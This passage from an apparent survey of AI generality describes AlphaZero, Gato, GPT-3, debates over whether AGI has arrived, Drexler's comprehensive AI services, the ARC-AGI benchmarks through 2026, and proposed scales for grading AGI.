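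AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search then explores many possible continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions, or have rarely been tried.

Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives the position a value of 0.1. The search explores 100 continuations and finds that the first move loses a piece. It ends up spending 20 continuations on that move, 70 on the second and 10 on the third, so AlphaZero will probably play the second. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

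l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), v is the network's value, p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. If the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training raises v. The second term is 1.14, and would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The last term penalizes large parameters (θ). The network gradually learns to predict the search's results, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

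In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. In a longer match, reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the program won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It also won 91.2% of its games against the champion shogi program Elmo, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program. It searched about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

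Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, though they called AlphaZero "a single system". A trained shogi network cannot play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026). AlphaZero was therefore a general method that produced three narrow players. It needed much less human help than the General Problem Solver, whose programmers had to supply a table of useful moves for every new domain. AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules and a format for representing boards and moves.

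DeepMind's next program, MuZero, could search without being given the rules. AlphaZero used a game engine to work out the position after each move. MuZero replaced the engine with learned functions, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One function turned what the program observed into an internal state, and another predicted the next state and reward after an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports superhuman play in the three board games and the best results at the time on Atari video games.

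In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) later trained a single network to play chess, a chess variant, Connect Four and Hex from text records of games. When it searched about 100 to 1,000 continuations per move, it reached grandmaster level in chess. It learned good moves from specialized game engines, including Stockfish, rather than through self-play.

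### Gato, one network trained on 604 tasks

Even with MuZero, researchers had trained separate parameters for each board game. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, another DeepMind network, which used the same parameters for every task. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat, navigate simulated worlds and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato handles all of these as sequence prediction. The researchers converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. For example, they rounded each force on a robot's joint to one of 1,024 levels. They trained the network to predict the next piece of text or the next action. Most of the data for games and robots came from specialist AI agents, each trained with rewards on its own task. Gato copied the specialists' actions and received no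 rewards itself. At test time, the researchers usually gave it part of a successful demonstration to indicate the task.

Reed and colleagues measured Gato on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the specialist's score. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games and stacked blocks about as well as a system trained only for stacking. Its conversation was often superficial or factually wrong.

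Sharing one network among many tasks made Gato worse at Atari games. When the researchers trained a network of the same size only on 51 Atari games, it beat the average human on 44 of them. They thought a larger Gato might catch up, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

"A Generalist Agent", the 2022 paper on Gato, tested whether learning some tasks helped with others. It left four tasks out of the training data of a smaller version of Gato, then trained that model briefly on demonstrations of each one and compared it with versions that had different earlier training or none.

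| New task | After training on all the other data | After training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a simulated pole | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | Helped, but no more than training on similar worlds | Helped |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

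Transfer seems to have depended on how similar the tasks were. The apple task has natural-looking images, so earlier practice with photographs may have helped, while the boxing game looks unlike anything else in the data. A more impressive result came from a real robot. Gato's block-stacking data had only shown a red block going on a blue one. After further training that included 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a system trained only on those demonstrations.

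Gato was much worse at learning new tasks without further training. In early tests, demonstrations of an unfamiliar task made no significant difference to its performance. It could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image might use more than a hundred. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on robots and simulated agents, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks.

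Later projects often started from a model that had already learned from text and images, because training a general agent from scratch takes so much computing power, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) explains. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one such agent, whose developers adapted an image-processing language model to control robots, navigate, play video games and operate a screen. In simulated scenes it had not seen before, the agent found and picked up objects in 83% of attempts.

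### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI had already taken a different route to breadth with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a language model further for each task, using thousands of examples or more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a large enough model could do a new task from instructions or a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it.

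GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token. Doing this well requires some knowledge of whatever the text describes, and its training text came from a huge variety of documents, so it had to learn about many subjects. Nobody had to list the subjects or collect separate data for each, because people had already written about them.

Documents also contain repeated tasks. For example, a vocabulary list might give English words with their French translations. To predict the next French word, a network has to recognize the pattern and apply it to a new English word. A user can use this ability by writing a prompt that looks like the start of such a list.

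In one test, the prompt contained examples such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession", followed by a new word with symbols inserted between its letters. GPT-3 had to supply the original word. In another, the researchers told it that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". GPT-3's parameters did not change during these tests, so whatever it picked up from one prompt had no effect on later ones.

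| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |

Brown and colleagues were unsure how much of this was learning and how much was recognizing a task from training. The word puzzles look like real learning, since GPT-3 could hardly do the first two from instructions alone and such puzzles are probably rare in its training text. In translation, the examples can only show the model which of its existing abilities to use, because a few examples are not enough to teach it French.

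Given a handful of examples, GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, so it could not have memorized most of the answers. But its accuracy fell to about 10% with five-digit numbers. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and it contradicted itself in longer texts. It was trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, so it learned much less efficiently overall than its performance with so few examples might suggest.

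Brown and colleagues expected prediction alone to reach its limits eventually. They suggested having systems learn objectives from people, adding images, and using reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a system's behaviour. Developers later used all three, and the resulting assistants can usually do a task given only an instruction.

### The claim that AGI had already arrived

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, claimed that models such as ChatGPT and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was general because people could program it to do many kinds of calculation.

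In their 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig listed five ways in which frontier language models were general: the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the types of data they could handle, the languages they used, and their ability to learn from a prompt. They considered the last especially important because it lets a model attempt any task that someone can describe, not only those in its training data. By their standard, a model trained on many tasks is still narrow if engineers chose all of them in advance. Gato would therefore count as narrow despite its 604 tasks, since it could not learn new ones from a prompt.

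Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They argued that fixing every flaw, including the ones that people share, would take superintelligence. They also warned that a good exam score means less for a model than for a person, because developers may have trained the model on very similar questions.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis argued that this standard was far too low. They objected that the models could not reliably follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up, and that Marcus's nine-year-old child was better at multiplying five-digit numbers. They added that having many uses does not make something intelligent. They gave the example of graphics chips, which are not considered AGI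 even though they turned out to be useful for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency.

The comparison with graphics chips is not very convincing, because a chip needs new software for each new use, while a language model can start from a description of the task. The complaint about reliability is more serious, because an employer cannot hand over a job to a system that can attempt every part of it but fails unpredictably. Both sides could agree on what the models did and still disagree about whether to call them general, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig required breadth, while Marcus and Davis also required dependable performance.

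The multiplication example is now out of date, since Claude Fable 5.2 can formalize mathematical proofs. Progress in chess has been less even. Of the models that *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested, only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average Chess.com player, who has a rating of 611. *Game Arena* (2026) rated ten leading models from February 2026 on its own scale. Gemini 3 Pro had 1325 and Grok 4 had 773, so Gemini would be expected to score about 96% against Grok. Both models are broad, so you can't tell much from breadth alone about how well a model does a particular task. Even Fable 5.2 sometimes attempts illegal moves.

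The dispute has continued as the models have improved. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes a Nature commentary in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. According to an interview page from MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas now goes further and regards intelligence itself as a form of prediction.

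### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a way to get general ability without a general system. He pointed out that companies can do far more than any one person because they divide work among specialists. An organic chemist and a financial manager need mostly different knowledge, so they can train separately and work in parallel. Drexler expected AI to develop in the same way, with many systems each providing a service such as translation or engineering design. Some would develop new services. If the collection could eventually provide any service people wanted, it would amount to general intelligence even if every system was fairly narrow. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

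Such a collection needs a way to match each request with the right service. Drexler suggested representing both as lists of numbers, so that similar tasks and services end up close together. In a simple version, the first number might measure how much a task involves language and the second how much it involves images. A request to caption a photograph could be (0.8, 0.6), and the services might be translation (1, 0), image recognition (0, 1) and captioning (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives scores of 0.8 for translation, 0.6 for image recognition and 0.96 for captioning, so the request goes to the captioning service. If no service scored high enough, the request could go to a system that develops new services.

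Drexler partly wanted to separate powerful AI from the picture of a single agent with its own long-term goal. A translation service might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but it could use all of that knowledge just to translate. It would have no reason to acquire resources or prevent its own shutdown. Some services could still be agents, but people would build them for particular tasks. Drexler did not think this made AI safe, and he warned that the services could help people commit crimes, create addictive products or build dangerous agents.

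Drexler also doubted that one system could generalize across all human knowledge, and wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" what that would mean. OpenAI published GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, a month later. Drexler has since accepted that language models can combine a broad range of abilities in a single system, which weakens his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to build.

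Today's assistants combine a broad model with some of the organization that Drexler described. Claude Fable 5.2 is a single broad network, but it can run other programs and divide a large job among subagents. These subagents can be general models with narrower instructions, so their roles may be specialized even if their knowledge is not. A single network can also contain specialized parts. Drexler cites a 2017 translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks, in which one component sent each piece of a sentence to a few of the experts. The experts had specialized during training without anyone assigning them subjects.

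Separate services are still easier to check than a single network, because people can inspect what passes between them and limit what information each one receives. A single network may divide the work internally in a way nobody can easily see. Drexler's argument that separate services are a safer design has therefore held up better than his forecast that breadth would have to come from them.

### Breadth without one fixed goal

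AlphaZero fits Legg and Hutter's earlier theory fairly well. Like AIXI, the theory's ideal agent, it chooses actions by looking ahead and estimating which will bring the best result, and it has a clear goal, winning the game. The first systems to become broad had learned to predict what people write, although the theory had suggested that a general system would be a much more powerful version of AlphaZero, with one goal that covered the whole world.

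GPT-3's training also had a single objective, but that is not necessarily the network's own goal. The text it was trained on expresses the goals of many people, and GPT-3 might continue one prompt as a doctor giving careful advice and another as a con artist writing to a victim. It is not obvious what GPT-3's final goal is.

A model trained on human text might pick up human-like motives from that text, even though general ability does not require them. Gato is a simpler example of behaviour carrying over from training data. It learned to play Atari games well by copying agents that had trained for high scores, without ever receiving a score as a reward.

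The older picture of an agent with a goal may still become more accurate as developers train broad models to complete long tasks. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2020 that virtual assistants might be better understood as acting towards goals than as only predicting text. Rewards for finishing tasks could give a model more stable goals than GPT-3 had, and the model could then use what it had learned from human text to pursue them.

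## Learning unfamiliar tasks as the test: ARC-AGI, 2019–2026

Language models since GPT-3 can attempt a huge range of tasks, but their developers also trained them on a huge range of text. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued in 2019 that high skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough knowledge of the task or enough practice. Deep Blue's programmers built in knowledge of chess, for example, and DeepMind gave AlphaZero enormous amounts of practice. Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system gains new skills.

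### Skill divided by what it cost

Chollet's measure has four parts besides skill itself.

- Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. For human-like intelligence, it is roughly the tasks that people can learn.
- Prior knowledge is what the system already has that bears on a task before it starts learning, whether from programmers or from evolution.
- Experience is the information the system takes in while it learns.
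- Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system learned from. It is low for a driver who practises and takes the test on the same streets, and higher if the test is in another country in heavy snow.

Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter did for the complexity of environments, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Leaving out some weights, the score for one task is:

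skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these scores over the whole scope.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill level, 1, at a new card game with a generalization difficulty of 6. Both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 4 units of experience, so it scores 6 ÷ (2 + 4) = 1. The second needs 58 units, so it scores 6 ÷ (2 + 58) = 0.1. If a programmer gave the second learner a strategy guide worth 56 units, it might need only 2 units of experience. But the guide counts as prior knowledge, so its score would still be 6 ÷ (58 + 2) = 0.1. The Legg–Hutter measure doesn't adjust for what an agent knew at the start.

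*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's idea, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. The doubt is reasonable, since a judge who took thirty years to become wise is still wise, and a machine that needed a lot of training to acquire a dangerous skill is as dangerous as one that needed little. But Chollet's definition separates learning from stored ability, which a plain test score does not.

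### Coloured grids

Along with the definition, Chollet released a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, up to 30 cells on a side, with up to ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain a hollow rectangle with one coloured cell inside, and the second the same rectangle filled with that colour. If the new grid has one rectangle with a red cell inside and another with a blue cell, the solver should fill the first with red and the second with blue.

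The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that a connected shape is an object. In theory, people and machines therefore start with roughly the same prior knowledge. Both also get only a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

The puzzles were much harder for machines. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, published that paper to introduce its newest benchmark. Language models that answered immediately also did badly, and larger ones did little better.

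Progress came with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve each one, compared with 30 for the original set. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of model scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

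The reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think gave testers a clue to how models may have become so good at the puzzles. The testers' prompt presented the puzzles as grids of digits and did not mention ARC or explain which colour each digit stood for. Gemini still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the usual ARC code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as strong evidence that Gemini had trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer could go further and have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, until it had covered millions of cases. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. If so, developers increased their models' skill by training on more data, which Chollet had designed the test to prevent.

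### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. The games have no instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far.

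The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from the rest. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Twenty-five of the games are public. The Foundation made the other 110 harder and unlike the public ones, so that practice on the public games would be less useful.

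A system's score on a level is (h ÷ a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. Each action gives the system one more observation, so the number of actions is a rough measure of the experience in Chollet's formula. Reasoning between actions does not count toward the total. To save money, the Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, since it could then score no more than 4% on that level.

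ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the Foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco to set the baseline. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen, and typically about ten people tried each game. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is the basis for its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, although people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, in the published data for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scores 48% on the public games fits the data much better than the claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, that humans reliably score above 90%. The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it leaves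 out everyone who got stuck.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading general-purpose model, at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning records to examine why two slightly later models also scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, an old arcade game, and wasted its moves on that theory. In another game, Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan for copying the target pattern.

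Opus also completed the first level of a third game in 37 actions, even though it wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that this mistake didn't matter. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus kept acting on a version of the same theory and never recovered.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and became the first leading model ARC Prize had verified as solving a complete game. According to passages Alberto quotes from ARC Prize's analysis, the model nearly always worked out the basic mechanics but failed when it had to combine many of them in a plan. Scores then rose very quickly.

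| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The semi-private set consists of 55 games that the Foundation keeps secret, though testing models on them over the internet carries a small risk of leaks. Other companies' models have caught up on this set. In November, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. But a model that does well on the older puzzles may still do badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

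### What the two setups measure

To play the game, a model needs software that passes it each new frame and controls how much of the earlier turns remains available to it. After GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July, OpenAI's researchers suspected that this software was at fault, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found.

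The Foundation's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, but the model could still see its past moves and some short notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 frames.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

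ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface, and a model loses points if it fails to write down something it will need. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, so it measures how well the model plays with the memory its developer designed for it. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard result.

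TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. With comparable setups, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump for two months.

The adapter could be unfair if it contained hints about the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes such software, which researchers built with a few public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the higher score therefore came from the researchers. But the Provider Adapter uses general features that any developer can switch on, and human testers also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The 99.9% score therefore seems better for comparing Astra with people, while the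 Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

Astra's best run with the adapter scored higher than its best Standard run and cost less. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the adapter run, or about $342 per game, and $26,098 on the Standard run. It paid human participants $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or roughly $18 per successful attempt. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a person's brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

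With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize's analysts found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need considerably more exploration than people, even when it eventually solved a game.

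### Weighing a perfect score

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI". Before any model came close to solving ARC-AGI-3, Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on the benchmark, had already told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that an unsolved ARC-AGI-3 would be good evidence that AGI had not arrived, but that solving it would not show that AGI had.

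One reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. A person learning to manage a shop faces customers who react differently from day to day, and may never find out whether a decision was the best one. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can discover fixed rules quickly, but weaker evidence that it could learn to run a shop.

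The score also covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it counts experience within a game but not what the player knew before starting. Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read, and it might also have practised on imitations of these games. Outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from such practice without knowing what was in its training data. One of Alberto's readers predicted in July that developers would beat the benchmark by building large collections of similar games.

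A specialized system can get a high score. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the Foundation's 2026 contest for programs that run offline, with 72.56%. Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. Opus 4.6, a more general system, scored 0.5% at the full launch, although it played different games.

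Astra's records are better evidence of learning than its total score. It invented a compact notation for each game, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a puzzle with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code, which human testers could not do. For a maze with guards, Astra started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. GPT-5.5 had treated an unfamiliar game as if it were Breakout, whereas Astra revised its model as play revealed new facts. Astra may have learned this way of working from earlier practice, but it still had to discover each game's rules.

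What Astra learns in a game also differs from a lasting skill. It keeps the rules in its notes and retained reasoning, much as GPT-3 could use examples in a prompt without any change to its parameters. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can use the lessons of one level in the next, but its designers made the games as different from each other as they could, so a player can carry little from one game to another. People who succeeded took a median of about eight minutes, whereas a trade or a science takes years to learn, and each stage depends on skills from earlier ones. A system could be excellent at such short problems and still be poor at building up knowledge in this way.

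### Working out a goal and having one

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, and describes an agent choosing targets from "its own intrinsic drive" as well as from cues in the game. The part about cues fits the test much better than the part about drive, because the prompt for every model includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." Models have to discover what counts as winning, but the testers have already told them to pursue it.

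The rule that a painted pattern has to match a target is a fact about the game, and so is the rule that a certain key rotates the container. Both would be as useful to a player who wanted to lose as to one who wanted to win, just as the dam planner's forecasts were also useful to an attacker.

A few human testers rushed through the session and abandoned hard games to try more of the easy ones, apparently because they had misunderstood how the $5 payments worked. The Foundation excluded them from its analysis because their results were poor evidence of how well they could have played, though their behaviour was some evidence of what they wanted. Astra's score measures how well the model pursued a goal that someone had given it, so it is evidence of ability but little evidence of any motive of the model's own. To look for such a motive, testers would have to leave out the instruction to win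 and see whether the model still steered towards the same kind of outcome in many different games.

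## Grading breadth: levels of AGI and profiles of human abilities, 2023–2026

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns short, closed games, which is only part of what people mean by general intelligence. Researchers have also tried to grade the full range of a system's abilities, either on a scale of levels or with tests of the main things human minds can do.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

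Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions of AGI and proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". They all worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel.

"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it, so an AGI does not have to think like a person, be conscious or have feelings. The paper sets aside Searle's "strong AI" as a criterion because scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness. A general system does not need physical skills, but it must be able to learn new tasks and recognize when it needs help from a person. A system qualifies once someone demonstrates its abilities, even if nobody deploys it.

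The scale combines five levels of performance with two kinds of breadth, narrow and general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
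| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

To reach a level, a general system has to meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but it was at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues therefore called it an Emerging AGI.

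Morris and colleagues' scale defines performance much more precisely than breadth. A system's level depends on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system is Expert at five, Competent at three and Emerging at two. It is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is eight tasks, but only an Emerging AGI if the pass mark is nine. Morris and colleagues did not set a pass mark. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite performing unevenly. They did not choose the tasks either, but called for a benchmark to which testers would keep adding new ones.

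A separate scale covers autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. Better abilities make more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. A company could build an Expert AGI and let it act only when someone asks it to. Neither scale measures what a system would pursue if it had the choice.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), finds that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

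### Five degrees of generality

AlphaGo played one game, while a Waymo robotaxi has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and follow traffic rules. On the DeepMind scale both are simply narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call that scale a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that forecasts of an AI agent's impact need to take account of how narrow or general it is. Above a zero level for systems that can do nothing, they propose five degrees:

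1. The agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to close relatives of that task.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. It works across several domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.
4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

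They place AlphaGo at 1, Waymo at 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3. By the same standard, AlphaZero's separate networks for chess, Go and shogi would each score 1, and the later network that learned four board games would score 2.

These degrees separate narrow systems well but are coarse for broad ones. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level, although the first could only chat and the second could also operate a computer. Placing a system at 4 also requires listing and counting the human cognitive domains, the problem that Morris and colleagues left open.

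Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade an agent's autonomy, its influence on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can handle. Waymo ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 on all three although it is narrower, so in practice a system can become more of an agent without becoming broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives, but none of their five degrees requires this.

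### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people varied mental tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory organizes the results into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each made up of narrower ones. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) used this theory to turn an informal definition into a score. Under its definition, an AI system is AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. The paper's 33 authors include Omohundro, Marcus and Bengio, who have very different views about AI.

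| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of a list of digits as it changes | 2 | 4 |
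| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a short text exactly after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Notice what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find a target quickly in a text or image | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Few people have such an uneven profile, because human abilities tend to be correlated. A person who is excellent at calculus can nearly always remember a conversation from last week, but it isn't safe to assume the same of GPT-5.

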